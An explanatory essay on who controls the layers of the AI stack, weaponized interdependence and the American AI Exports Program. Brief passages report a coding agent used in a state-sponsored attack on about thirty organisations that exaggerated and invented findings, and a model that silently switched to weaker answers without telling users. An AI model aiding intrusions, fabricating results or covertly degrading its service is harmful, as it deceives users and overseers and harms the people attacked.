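# Control of the AI Stack by One Country and the Case for a Multipolar AI Ecosystem

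## What an AI stack is and which countries control its layers

The AI stack is the chain of products and services behind an AI system: chips and their manufacture, data centres and cloud services, models, data, and the applications that users see. A chatbot, for example, needs a trained model, the model needs data and a building full of specialised chips, and making the chips requires factories and machines that very few firms can build. Analysts divide the stack into different numbers of layers. *The AI supply chain*, a Bank for International Settlements paper by Gambacorta and Shreeti, uses five. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* uses eight, because it adds raw materials, energy, networks and devices. Liu and Turobov's *AI supply chain country report* (2026) uses 14 layers and 137 separate elements.

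Firms in the United States and China supply most of these layers, and a few firms elsewhere supply essential parts. A supplier country is one whose laws bind such firms, and a dependent country is one that relies on foreign firms for one or more layers. Some governments and scholars fear that a country holding every layer could monitor other countries and cut off their access, so they want several independent suppliers. Others prefer a single leading country that is either trusted or bound by rules.

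### One request from a hospital

Suppose a doctor in Lisbon asks an AI tool to turn her notes on a patient into a discharge letter. She sees only the application, which a Portuguese software firm sells to her hospital. The application sends her notes to a model owned by OpenAI, a company in San Francisco. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, OpenAI gets its computing power mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, all American companies. If a Microsoft data center in Ireland processes the request, Irish and EU law apply to the data center, Portuguese and EU law to the hospital and its records, and American law to OpenAI and Microsoft.

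Nvidia, a Californian firm that outsources its manufacturing, probably designed the chip that does the arithmetic in the data center. TSMC made the chip in Taiwan with machines from the Dutch firm ASML. The fast memory beside the chip most likely came from South Korea, and a refinery in China probably processed some of the rare metals in the surrounding electronics.

OpenAI and Microsoft handle the doctor's notes every time she presses the button. TSMC, ASML and the memory maker finished their work before she typed anything, and they never see her notes.

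### Who controls each layer

Chip design is largely American. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) attributes over 60% of the world's AI computing power to Nvidia and much of the remainder to Google and Amazon. Huawei, the main Chinese designer, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Nvidia may be losing share to Google, another American designer, since the computing power of Google's chip shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

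TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI. Its American expansion began operating in 2025, but its most advanced processes remain in Taiwan. The widely cited figure of 92% of the most advanced chips, which appears in Späth's *The Great AI Game* (2026), comes from a 2021 study and deserves less weight than its precision suggests. TSMC depends on ASML, the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits onto silicon. These machines contain German optics, according to Brookings' *Making the case for a third AI technology stack* (2025), and critical American components.

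A processor is only useful if data reaches it quickly enough. High-bandwidth memory, a stack of memory chips inside the same package, supplies that data. Good figures on its makers are hard to find. *AI Supply Chain Physical Flow Visualization*, an unsigned web page, gives SK Hynix of South Korea about 57% to 62% of the market and Samsung, also South Korean, about 22%, though the ranking is more reliable than the percentages. Epoch AI thinks the output of China's Huawei could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if it cannot buy memory abroad.

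Finished chips go into data centres, where a country's "share of AI computing power" can refer to where the chips are, who owns them, or how many there are. The best recent figures come from customs records. Epoch AI found that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The remaining 18% is spread across all other countries, and Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026) gives the same figure for the period to June 2026. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Chinese-language news report on the same data, adds that the American share of new capacity reached 78% in the first half of 2026, and that China's share looks much larger when measured by number of chips, because many of its chips are less powerful.

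| What the figure counts | Period | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power, by where the chips ended up | Since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | Epoch AI |
| New computing power | First half of 2026 | 78% | not given | 何 |
| Number of AI chips | Since 2022 | not given | about 18% | 何 |
| Computing power, by owner | End of 2025 | 71% (five largest owners only) | just over 5% | Epoch AI, Epoch AI |
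| Performance of known large clusters | May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | Epoch AI |

The figures in the last row, which many articles still quote, come from a dataset that covered only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the Chinese numbers in such data as lower bounds. The difference between the older 15% and the newer 10% is therefore not enough to conclude that China's share has dropped by a third.

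Smuggling makes China's share even less certain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought chips equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s into China through 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000, or roughly a third of China's total. Even the highest estimate is less than a tenth of the 17.1 million H100-equivalents that Stanford HAI counts worldwide, so smuggling could change China's share noticeably but not bring it close to the American share.

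The five owners in the table are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, and several of them rent computing power to the rest of the world as cloud services. Brookings reports that 74% of EU member states rely at least partly on American cloud providers, while 14% use European ones. India has its own public computing programme, but much of its model development still depends on American clouds, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

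The two leading countries are closer together in models. According to the curated list that Stanford HAI uses, American organisations produced 50 notable models in 2025, Chinese organisations 30 and South Korean organisations 5. Each model counts equally, whether it is a modest model or a frontier model (one among the most capable in existence). Dan Wang, writing in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November 2026, puts the leading American laboratories six to nine months ahead of their Chinese counterparts in capability.

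There is no measure of each country's data comparable to a count of its chips. Much training text comes from the public internet, which Chinese and American developers can access equally. The Institute for Progress notes that Chinese developers can also draw on data from Chinese technology companies and state surveillance that American developers lack. A dependent country usually has some data of its own, such as hospital records, archives and text in its languages, which may be why governments write about data so much. In the 117 policy documents that Liu and Turobov analysed, about a third of all references to parts of the supply chain concerned four of its 137 elements, including national datasets and the rules for hosting data. A third of the elements were not mentioned.

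### No country holds every layer

In February 2025 the American vice-president, J.D. Vance, said that the United States "possesses all components across the full AI stack". Brookings disputes this, and the figures above support its objection. An American firm designs the chip, but a Taiwanese firm makes it on a Dutch machine. The United States does have influence over some of those foreign firms. Späth explains that ASML's machines need American parts, so Washington could press the Dutch government to refuse export licences for China by threatening to cut off the supply.

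China has different gaps. It cannot buy ASML's best machines. Former ASML engineers have built a copy in a Shenzhen laboratory, but in June 2026 it was unclear whether it fully worked. China does refine about 90% of the world's rare earths, the metals that chipmakers and the wider electronics industry need, so ore mined elsewhere largely passes through Chinese plants. Rhodium Group judges that China is the only country with a credible path to a high degree of self-sufficiency on its own, but Epoch AI estimates that it is currently 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to semiconductor supply shocks. Späth considers independent access to all the layers out of reach for every other country, however much it spends.

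### Hosted and open-weight models

The doctor in Lisbon used a hosted model. Her notes went to a server, the model wrote the letter there, and only the letter came back. Software usually reaches a hosted model through an API, a standard way for one program to send requests to another. Stanford HAI counts 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 as released this way. The developer of a hosted model decides which version runs, can replace it at any time, and can stop serving a customer. In June 2026, Anthropic switched off its two most advanced models worldwide in response to an American export order, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026).

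An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its weights, or parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training. Anyone can download the file of weights and run the model without the developer's servers, though some licences forbid commercial use or attach other conditions. If the Lisbon hospital ran such a model on its own machines, the notes would never leave the building, and the developer could not take back the hospital's copy. Chinese firms hold nine of the top ten places for quality among open models, according to CSET.

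Running a model locally still takes hardware, and the largest models need a lot of it. Kimi K3, which the Chinese firm Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up 2.8 terabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model takes 35 of them. A hospital might manage a smaller model on one or two machines, but it would probably rent cloud servers for the largest ones. Its requests would then go to the cloud company instead of the model's developer. Some firms also sell the model and the hardware together. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI offers foreign governments a package that runs on their own premises, though CSET considers the buyers still dependent on Chinese technology.

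### Location, ownership and law

Political debate often confuses three separate facts: where the patient's notes are stored, who owns the company that stores them, and which country can legally give that company orders. In the example, the notes are stored in Ireland on servers owned by Microsoft, an American company. Brookings notes that under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, US law enforcement agencies can compel American providers to give them access to data on servers abroad. Moving the server from Dublin to Lisbon would therefore not change that legal power.

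*Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) makes the same distinction between data localisation, a legal duty to store data inside the country, and data sovereignty, which also requires control over the technology that stores and processes it. A country can require data localisation and still let a foreign company manage all the storage and processing.

The three facts can point to different countries in manufacturing as well. ASML is a Dutch company that builds its machines in the Netherlands, yet American export rules apply to it because of the parts it buys. Nexperia, a chipmaker in the Netherlands, has a Chinese owner. In 2025 the Dutch and Chinese governments each used their power over the part of the company in their own country. The Dutch government moved to take control of the European business, and China responded with export controls on Nexperia chips made in China, which disrupted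 carmakers, according to RUSI, a British defence institute.

Statistics can also mislead, because a firm's headquarters and its operations can be in different countries. Liu and Turobov record firms headquartered in Switzerland in nine positions in the supply chain, but only one of the activities they track takes place there. Vietnam has the reverse pattern, with one position through its own firms and four through work done in the country. Liu and Turobov stress that having a headquarters or a factory in a country is not enough to establish that its government controls the activity.

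### AI sovereignty and polarity

AI sovereignty is the degree to which a country controls the AI it uses. It makes most sense layer by layer, since a country can run its own language models on rented American servers, as India partly does; CSET calls this "partial sovereignty". Singh and Sengupta turn the idea into a formula. They score a country from 0 to 1 on its control of data (D), computing power (C) and models (M), and on how well its AI reflects local languages and values (N), then take a weighted sum:

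S = w_D·D + w_C·C + w_M·M + w_N·N, where the weights add up to 1.

Control of models depends partly on the product of data (D) and computing power (C), so a country without computers to train models on gains little control over them by spending on data. The weights given to each component of the total score are political choices. The total also hides differences between countries. With equal weights, a country that scores 0.8 on data and values but 0.2 on computing power and models gets 0.5, the same as a country that scores 0.5 on everything, although a foreign supplier's decisions would affect the two quite differently.

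In a unipolar world one country or project dominates AI, and in a multipolar one several independent countries or projects have comparable capability. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, calls the present bipolar, with the United States and China dominant and middle powers such as India, Japan and the EU hoping for a multipolar future. The bipolar label fits models better than hardware, because a lead of six to nine months in models looks like a contest between two powers, while a seven-to-one ratio in computing power is closer to dominance by one. Bego (2026), in the Chatham House report *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, says that trends including defence spending and the pursuit of technological sovereignty could start a shift towards a multipolar AI market.

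## The case that one country's stack would let it monitor and control others

No country controls every layer of the AI stack, so the fear of one country controlling them all is based largely on what governments have done with other networks. The usual starting point is *Weaponized Interdependence*, a 2019 article by the political scientists Farrell and Newman. It explains how the United States turned banking and internet systems into instruments of state power, though private firms had built them for their own convenience.

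### Hubs and the powers they give

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, recounts Albert Hirschman's 1945 argument that a large state could steer its trade toward smaller partners and then exploit their dependence. A small country can escape that pressure by finding another buyer or seller. Farrell and Newman study cases where switching partners doesn't help, because dealings with every partner run through the same place.

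Such places, or hubs, tend to form without anyone planning them. A bank gains most by joining the payment system that other banks already use. A central firm also learns from all the business that passes through it, which makes it more attractive still. In the simplest mathematical model of this process, preferential attachment, the probability that a newcomer links to member i is

P(i) = k_i / (k_1 + k_2 + … + k_n),

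where k_i is the number of links that member i already has. If one member has 80 links and another has 20, the next newcomer is four times as likely to choose the larger one, so the gap of 60 links tends to grow. Real networks only roughly follow the formula. Farrell and Newman need no more than the rough result: a few members end up with most of the links, and a challenger can displace them only by persuading many users to move at once.

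A state with authority over a hub gains monitoring power, the ability to obtain other countries' information through the hub, and cutoff power, the ability to deny or degrade access to it. Farrell and Newman call the first the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a few guards could watch every inmate. They call the second the chokepoint effect. Britain had both powers before the First World War. Its military planners could see where strategic goods were going because of London's role in trade finance and insurance, and British firms ran most of the communications that international trade relied on.

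According to Farrell and Newman, a state must meet two conditions to use a hub, even one on its own territory. It needs jurisdiction, meaning physical control of the hub or legal authority over the firm that runs it. It also needs domestic institutions that are able and willing to act, such as an agency with the legal power to demand records. European privacy law, for example, limits the data that internet providers may collect or keep, so European governments have less data to demand from them.

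### SWIFT, the banking case

Banks use SWIFT to send one another payment instructions. In the 1970s First National City Bank of New York was promoting its own messaging system, and competitors in Europe and America worried about relying on it. In 1973 they founded SWIFT as a cooperative, with headquarters near Brussels to stay out of the rivalry between New York and London. About 500 firms in 22 countries used SWIFT in 1977. By 2016 some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries did, and nearly all banks relied on this single hub.

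In 1992 an international body that fights money laundering asked SWIFT for access to its records. SWIFT refused and resisted similar requests for the rest of the decade. In the interview *Henry Farrell and Abe Newman on Weaponized Interdependence* (Krugman, 2026), Farrell recalls that the US Treasury sided with SWIFT in those years because it thought its job included protecting the financial system from American security agencies.

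The Treasury changed its mind after the attacks of September 11, 2001. It concluded that it could legally subpoena SWIFT, which kept a copy of its data in Virginia, and it began secretly searching the records for terrorist finance. When the programme became public, some European politicians objected, but the dominant coalition in EU politics quietly accepted it as long as Washington shared what it found. SWIFT was about as central to banking in 2000 as in 2002, but by 2002 the Treasury had become willing to use it.

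In 2012, a US Senate committee adopted language that threatened SWIFT with sanctions, the EU then prohibited it from serving listed Iranian banks, and SWIFT disconnected them. Restoring access became one of Iran's main demands in the nuclear negotiations and part of the 2015 deal. Farrell and Newman think that the EU would probably not have acted without American pressure, and that Washington might have struggled against united European opposition. In 2018, the United States left the nuclear deal and threatened new sanctions. The EU resisted, but SWIFT removed key Iranian institutions anyway, saying that it was protecting the stability of the financial system. SWIFT was within American reach despite having its headquarters in Belgium, and Washington seems to have needed European support less than Farrell and Newman's view implies.

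### The internet case

The internet's designers meant it to have no centre, but by 2019 roughly 300 cables carried 97% of intercontinental traffic, and a handful of American companies handled a huge share of the world's data. The United States used this position to gather information on a large scale, as the Snowden disclosures revealed in 2013, but made little attempt to cut other countries off from the internet.

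Farrell and Newman give two reasons for this restraint. Washington lacked the legal tools to make online companies exclude foreigners, as it could with banks, and several administrations believed that an open internet served American interests. We cannot tell from this case which explanation is right, since either would produce the same behaviour. The difference matters for AI because a new president can change a policy much faster than Congress can build a new legal system. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude from the American export order of June 2026 that producer governments have both the legal power and the political will to decide who uses frontier models.

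Farrell and Newman's study, which they call a "plausibility probe", also covers only two cases, both with the United States at the centre.

### From banking to technology

*The Weaponized World Economy*, a 2025 Foreign Affairs essay by the scholars who developed the theory, describes a world in which many states use such methods. It says the United States has exploited chokepoints in finance, information and technology for over two decades and now faces countries with chokepoints of their own.

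They also applied the idea to American allies. *The Enshittification of American Power* compares fighter aircraft, the dollar and satellite networks to online platforms. The writer Cory Doctorow coined "enshittification" for platforms that treat their users well until it is too hard to leave, then exploit them. An ally that buys F-35 fighters needs years of maintenance, so the seller keeps its leverage after the sale. In *The enshittification of American hegemony*, Farrell gives the example of the American threat to deny Ukraine Starlink satellite internet to win concessions on minerals. Allied leaders have begun to talk the same way. Fishman (2026), in *How to Fight an Economic War*, quotes the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, telling the World Economic Forum that great powers had begun using "economic integration as weapons".

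### The argument about AI, premise by premise

Applied to AI, the argument has eight premises:

1. AI reaches most of its users through a few hubs, because few firms can afford to build the best models and the largest data centres.
2. One country's law binds the firms that run those hubs.
3. That country's government has the legal means to give the firms orders, and is willing to use them.
4. The firms handle other countries' information in readable form, and AI makes it cheap to analyse.
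5. Other countries' hospitals, power grids and armed forces rely on the service so heavily that losing it would quickly do serious harm.
6. Whoever trains and updates a model can influence what it tells its users or does for them, and the users would have trouble noticing.
7. A country that lost the service could not replace it before the harm was done.
8. A government facing that harm would rather change its policy than endure it.

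If all eight are true, the supplier country can read much of what other countries' officials and companies write, and can often get its way without switching anything off. Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* states that "the mere fact of dependence creates leverage."

### What AI adds to the older cases

SWIFT's messages were easy to search because they followed a standard format. Emails, medical notes and draft speeches have no standard format, and an intelligence agency can copy far more of them than its staff can read. Farrell and Newman described the United States copying data in bulk and mining it later, and AI could make that mining much cheaper. An analyst who reads 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year gets through 30 million words, or about 40 million tokens, the word fragments by which AI companies charge for text. At an illustrative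 price of one dollar per million tokens, a model could process the same material for $40.

An agency that used AI to search a foreign ministry's files would still need people to check the findings, although better models should reduce that work. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent to attack roughly thirty organisations. The agent did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, including sorting the stolen data, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. It also exaggerated some findings and invented others, so people had to check them.

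The premise about dependence covers both how a country uses AI and how much. Just Security defines AI coercion as using or withholding AI systems, networks and hardware to influence another nation, and describes AI as embedded in power grids, finance, healthcare, logistics and defence. A provider can cut off access to a hosted model immediately, whereas chips a country has already bought keep working after their maker stops selling to it.

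Woodward and Rogoyski make the military version of this point. Attackers now use frontier models to find weaknesses in software, so defenders may need equally good models to find them first. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that, over eighteen months, the best public models had gone from making almost no progress on a simulated corporate attack to completing more than half of it, for about £65 an attempt. A country that lost access to frontier models could have weaker tools than its attackers. Woodward and Rogoyski consider this mostly a future danger, because basic security failures still cause most break-ins.

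SWIFT delivers a bank's message as the bank wrote it, but a model composes its own answers. This gives its developer shaping power, the ability to influence what the model tells users or does for them. In June 2026 Anthropic released a model that switched to a weaker one when a request looked like distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) reports that users received no notice of these switches until Anthropic, facing criticism, made them visible two days later. Anthropic was protecting its technology rather than spreading a political message, but the episode showed that a developer can lower the quality of some answers without telling users.

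### Why several layers can be worth more than their sum

Suppose a supplier country withdraws a hosted model from another country's hospitals. The hospitals might need two weeks to switch to a hosted model from a third country, two months to set up an open-weight model on rented servers, or eighteen months to buy and run their own hardware. These times are invented for illustration. The hospitals will take the fastest route still open, so the harm depends on which routes the supplier country can also close.

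| What the supplier country also blocks | Fastest route left | Time without the service |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Another hosted model | 2 weeks |
| Rented servers | Another hosted model | 2 weeks |
| Other hosted models | An open-weight model on rented servers | 2 months |
| Both | The hospitals' own hardware | 18 months |

Blocking only rented servers adds no delay, and blocking only other hosted models adds about six weeks, but blocking both adds more than seventeen months. A country that also controlled chips could refuse to sell the hospitals new hardware, although it could not shut down the chips they already owned.

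*Hosting is not capturing* (2026) gives the general rule that a foreign state holds a chokepoint when it controls the only channel through which a country can get something critical, and that nobody holds one when the country has several channels. Holding many layers of the stack also helps a supplier country close channels it does not own. For example, if a third country's model runs on the supplier's chips, the supplier could threaten to stop selling them.

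Customers can have fewer practical alternatives than the number of suppliers suggests. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) notes that a customer that changes chips may have to rewrite software and retrain engineers, even when the rival chip's specifications look equivalent. The same paper describes the present as "asymmetric interdependence" rather than "supremacy", because even the strongest countries still need one another's layers. A country that held every layer would not face that restraint, since no other country could respond to its cutoff with one of their own.

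Controlling extra layers adds less to a country's power to monitor others. A country whose law reaches both the model developer and the cloud company can keep monitoring hospitals that move from a hosted model to rented servers. Reaching the chip factory too would give it almost no further information, because the factory doesn't handle the hospitals' records.

### GPS and the possibility of denial

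GPS, the American satellite navigation system, shows how countries respond to a foreign service that is free and works well but that its owner can withhold. Its satellites broadcast a signal and receivers send nothing back, so the system lets Washington cut other countries off but not monitor them.

For years the United States deliberately made the public GPS signal less accurate. Clinton (2000) ended the practice in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, saying that civilians would be able to locate themselves up to ten times more precisely. An official American page, *Selective Availability*, states that the government has no intent ever to degrade the signal again, and also that the military is developing ways to deny GPS to adversaries within a region. The government repeated its promise in *Special Notices Regarding GPS Selective Availability*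 on September 17, 2001, six days after the attacks on New York and Washington. In 2007 it decided to buy the next generation of satellites without the degradation feature. An archived version of *Selective Availability* explains that this would remove a source of uncertainty that had concerned civilian users, which suggests that seven years without degradation had not fully reassured them.

China began work on BeiDou, its own satellite navigation system, in 1994. Jamestown Foundation's *BeiDou And Strategic Advancements in PRC Space Navigation* connects the decision to an incident in 1993, when a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, was stranded in the Indian Ocean for 24 days and Beijing accused the United States of jamming its GPS. Chan's *'Unforgettable humiliation' led to development of GPS equivalent* cites a retired Chinese officer who traced the programme instead to the Taiwan Strait missile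 crisis of 1996. China claimed that GPS interference made it lose control of a missile during that crisis. BeiDou was already two years old by then, so the missile episode can only have strengthened an existing motive. Both accounts of interference are Chinese allegations. If both are false, BeiDou is even better evidence for the argument, because the mere belief that Washington could deny the signal was enough to start a programme costing billions of yuan.

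Europe's Galileo, which began offering services in 2016, fits the same pattern. The EU wanted a system under civilian control that would work whatever the American military did with GPS. Russia's GLONASS fits less well. The Soviet Union launched the first GLONASS satellite in 1982, during the Cold War, and would have been very unlikely to rely on an enemy's satellites to guide its forces, whatever the American policy on GPS.

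BeiDou reached worldwide coverage in 2020, 26 years after work on it began. A country that starts building an alternative only after it loses access may therefore wait a long time for it.

### Grades of control

Writers use "control" to mean very different things, and evidence for a mild form is often taken as evidence for a severe one. Every form requires the first three premises (hubs exist, a government has jurisdiction over them, and that government is able and willing to act), but the other requirements vary.

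| What the supplier country does | Example | Further premises needed |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors | Reads a ministry's requests to a model | Readable data and cheap analysis (4) |
| Denies one service | Closes a foreign company's account | None |
| Harms a country by denial | Disables a model that hospitals use daily | Heavy dependence (5) and no quick replacement (7) |
| Shapes opinion | Has a model present its foreign policy favourably | Influence that users do not notice (6) |
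| Wins one concession | Demands mineral rights in return for continued service | Dependence (5), no quick replacement (7) and a government that gives way (8) |
| Dictates policy | Sets a country's trade and defence policy for years | The same three, on every important issue and for years |

Monitoring can help a government control another country by showing which services that country most depends on, and so which ones to threaten to cut off. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a more extreme outcome than the one in the table's last row, a "strategic monopoly" on power, which would require a military breakthrough large enough to upset the nuclear balance.

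A proven cutoff establishes only the claim in the second row. The Iranian case supports a stronger claim, because Iran's loss of access to SWIFT became a bargaining point in a negotiation. But Iran was under many other sanctions at the time, and it limited its nuclear programme without giving up the rest of its foreign policy.

### The weakest premises

The higher grades depend most on the premise that governments give way (8), which has the least support. As *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) notes, scholars have long doubted that economic sanctions work. A government may care more about the disputed policy than about the lost service, and it may expect one concession to invite another demand. Defenders of the argument can reply that a country whose hospitals and power grid ran on foreign AI would face more pressure than most targets of sanctions. That reply requires a strong form of the premise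 about heavy dependence (5), but Just Security describes the functions involved as only "fast becoming" essential.

The claim that a country cannot find a replacement (7) is much more plausible over a month than over twenty years. Farrell told Krugman that weaponized interdependence was never an equilibrium, because each use of a chokepoint encourages other countries to defend themselves or retaliate. Farrell and Newman saw this in 2018, when an American decision to exclude the Chinese firm ZTE from global supply chains pushed Beijing to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips. A supplier country may therefore have to choose between using its power now and keeping it for later. BeiDou took 26 years to complete, which suggests that a supplier could still gain a lot before others replaced it.

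AI may also be a weaker hub than SWIFT (1). A bank that leaves SWIFT loses its easiest connection to thousands of other banks, whereas a hospital that changes models stays connected to other hospitals, and its doctors may barely notice the difference. Farrell and Newman accept that their theory does not fit markets with many interchangeable suppliers, such as oil. Just Security replies that the AI supply chain is the opposite of a diffuse commodity market. That is right about ASML's lithography machines but much less convincing about models, because several firms in two countries compete closely to supply them.

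A supplier country also cannot count on being the only one with a chokepoint. *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot* (Farrell, 2026) describes a bill in the US Congress that would stop ASML from selling even its older machines to China, and notes that China might respond by withholding rare earths. Farrell and his co-authors compare this to an arms race, in which each country's attempt to protect itself makes the others feel less safe. Fear of retaliation could discourage cutoffs while each side still needs the other, but it could also drive both to build complete stacks, which would free them to cut each other off.

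The premise about shaping what models say (6) is the hardest to test, because people who were successfully influenced would not know it. Anthropic's unannounced switch affected a narrow class of technical requests and lasted two days. A government that wanted to slant political answers abroad would have to do it across millions of conversations, through a company whose employees might object. Outside researchers would also be comparing the model's answers with those of rival models.

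## The case for one leading stack, with or without binding limits

A government can take the danger of monitoring and cutoffs seriously without wanting several AI suppliers. It may expect one country's technology to dominate whatever anyone does and prefer that country to be the United States, which has been the basis of American policy since July 2025. Or it may accept American dominance on condition that American law limits how the US government can use it, as *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) proposes.

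### The American AI Exports Program

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*. Its stated aims are to secure America's "continued technological dominance" and to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. Trump gave the Department of Commerce 90 days to set up an American AI Exports Program, but companies could not apply until April 2026.

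Companies apply in groups called consortia. The official rules, the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), require each group to cover five layers: hardware and cloud services, data pipelines, models, cybersecurity, and applications. A group does not need a buyer to apply. If the Commerce Department approves the package, American officials add it to a "menu" that they show to foreign governments and companies. Customers can order some layers without the rest.

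According to *Promoting the Stack*, a paper by the research institute IAPS, White House science director Michael Kratsios said the programme sells whole stacks because foreign governments, especially in poorer countries, struggle to navigate the American industry's many products, while Chinese companies sell simple, ready-made packages. IAPS also sees an advantage for Washington, because a country that buys American chips as part of a package commits to American models too, when it might otherwise have run Chinese ones on the same chips.

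### Who can take part

A consortium's lead company must be American. No member, subcontractor or local partner may come from, or be controlled by, a "country of concern", chiefly China. Firms from other countries can join, but the rules reserve the most important roles for American companies.

For hardware, Commerce presumes that a package is American enough if at least 51% of the hardware's value comes from manufacturing in the United States, including services associated with that manufacturing. If the hardware costs $100 million and American manufacturing accounts for $45 million, the package is $6 million short. Commerce may ask the consortium to adjust the package, but can also approve it as it stands. That leeway matters because so much of the hardware is made in Taiwan and South Korea. The American share of an Nvidia chip made in Taiwan would depend largely on whether Nvidia's design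 work counts as a service associated with manufacturing.

The rules for models are stricter. Americans must own and control at least 51% of the company that owns the model. A foreign open-weight model, such as one from France, can still qualify if an American company deploys and supports it, but Commerce will not approve any package that contains an open-weight model from a Chinese developer. GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) points out that this excludes DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi. A country worried about cutoffs has most reason to want open models, and the ban excludes most of the best ones because Chinese firms lead in this area.

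Commerce can make an exception for a foreign "national champion", which may supply the model or lead the hardware layer, but only in a package for its own country. Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, presented the idea as a way for countries to complete their stack without giving up on their own AI industry. GPPi, a Berlin think tank, gives the example of the French developer Mistral, which could provide the model in a package for France that used American chips and cloud services. Outside France, Mistral could take part only on lesser terms, for instance if an American company deployed one of Mistral's open-weight models. The exception lets a national champion keep a place in its home market but gives it much less help in becoming an exporter.

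### What approval is worth

An approved consortium may receive introductions to foreign officials, faster review of its export licences and referrals to government lenders, but Commerce does not guarantee any of these.

The public money available is small by the industry's standards. The Institute for Progress (IFP) calculates that the two main lenders have about $305 billion to lend or invest over six years, roughly $51 billion a year, and they must also finance mines, power plants and other projects. IFP expects the largest American cloud companies to invest $650 billion in AI in 2026 alone. Public money is therefore unlikely to change what American companies do in Germany or Japan, though it could determine whether a project in a small or poor market goes ahead.

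Faster licensing may be worth more wherever American chips need an export licence, as IAPS notes. In November 2026 Commerce extended that requirement to advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it considers likely smuggling routes. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which sets out the requirement, exempts companies headquartered in the United States if they meet reporting requirements.

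A Brazilian company now needs the US government's permission to buy its own advanced chips, while an American cloud company building a data centre in Brazil does not. Whether or not Commerce intended this, the rule makes it easier for Brazilians to rent American computing power than to own it. IFP had urged the government to concentrate its export promotion in countries including Brazil and Indonesia.

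### The first 33 packages

By July 2026 Commerce had received 78 applications. David Fogel, a Commerce official, said this was three times the expected number (IANS, 2026, *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race*). GPPi cites a Politico report in which former Commerce officials called it far fewer than expected. The number measures sellers' interest, because companies could apply without having a customer.

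Commerce announced the first 33 packages on November 16, 2026. By then it had replaced "AI" in the programme's name with "SI", for "Super Intelligence". One of the packages comes from Salesforce, the American business software company. According to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026), it runs on Salesforce's own cloud platform, with data management by Informatica, and its AI agents use models from Salesforce and other companies.

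A foreign ministry that bought this package would rent a service. Salesforce would handle the ministry's data, and an American order to Salesforce could end the service. The ministry can choose among many companies on the menu, but American law binds the lead company in every package. Commerce set a second round to open on November 30, in which companies can seek support for a single deal without offering a full stack.

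### Pax Silica

The United States does not hold every layer of the stack, so it also needs foreign suppliers. Pax Silica is a State Department initiative to make the AI supply chain more resilient by working with allies. Germany and the EU joined in June 2026, according to GPPi. That month the United States announced new projects to expand the initiative, Combs (2026) reported in *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*. In August the State Department added a programme to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026).

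GPPi contrasts Pax Silica's language of partnership with the export programme's message, which it sums up as "buy American". The two policies fit together reasonably well because allies help supply the parts and materials, and American companies sell the finished stack. The America First Policy Institute's supportive paper, *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China*, pairs them in a plan to make American AI "the global default".

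The value of membership could vary a lot between countries. The Netherlands has ASML, so the United States would have to consider retaliation before cutting it off, while a country that only buys the finished product has nothing comparable to withhold.

### Why supporters want an American standard

Supporters assume that some country's stack will become the standard in much of the world. The White House's *AI Action Plan* calls for turning America's lead into "an enduring global alliance". It also warns that failing to meet foreign demand would be an "unforced error" that sends countries to America's rivals, according to PYMNTS's *President Trump's AI Action Plan Calls for Chatbot Free Speech*.

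Their precedent is 5G, the mobile network technology. Just Security's *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026) warns of a repeat, with Chinese infrastructure built deep into the digital systems of developing countries. IFP explains how early sales could have a similar effect in AI through what it calls "stickiness". A customer of an American cloud service tends to use American computing power, platforms and applications together, so a Chinese competitor would have to match all of them to win that customer.

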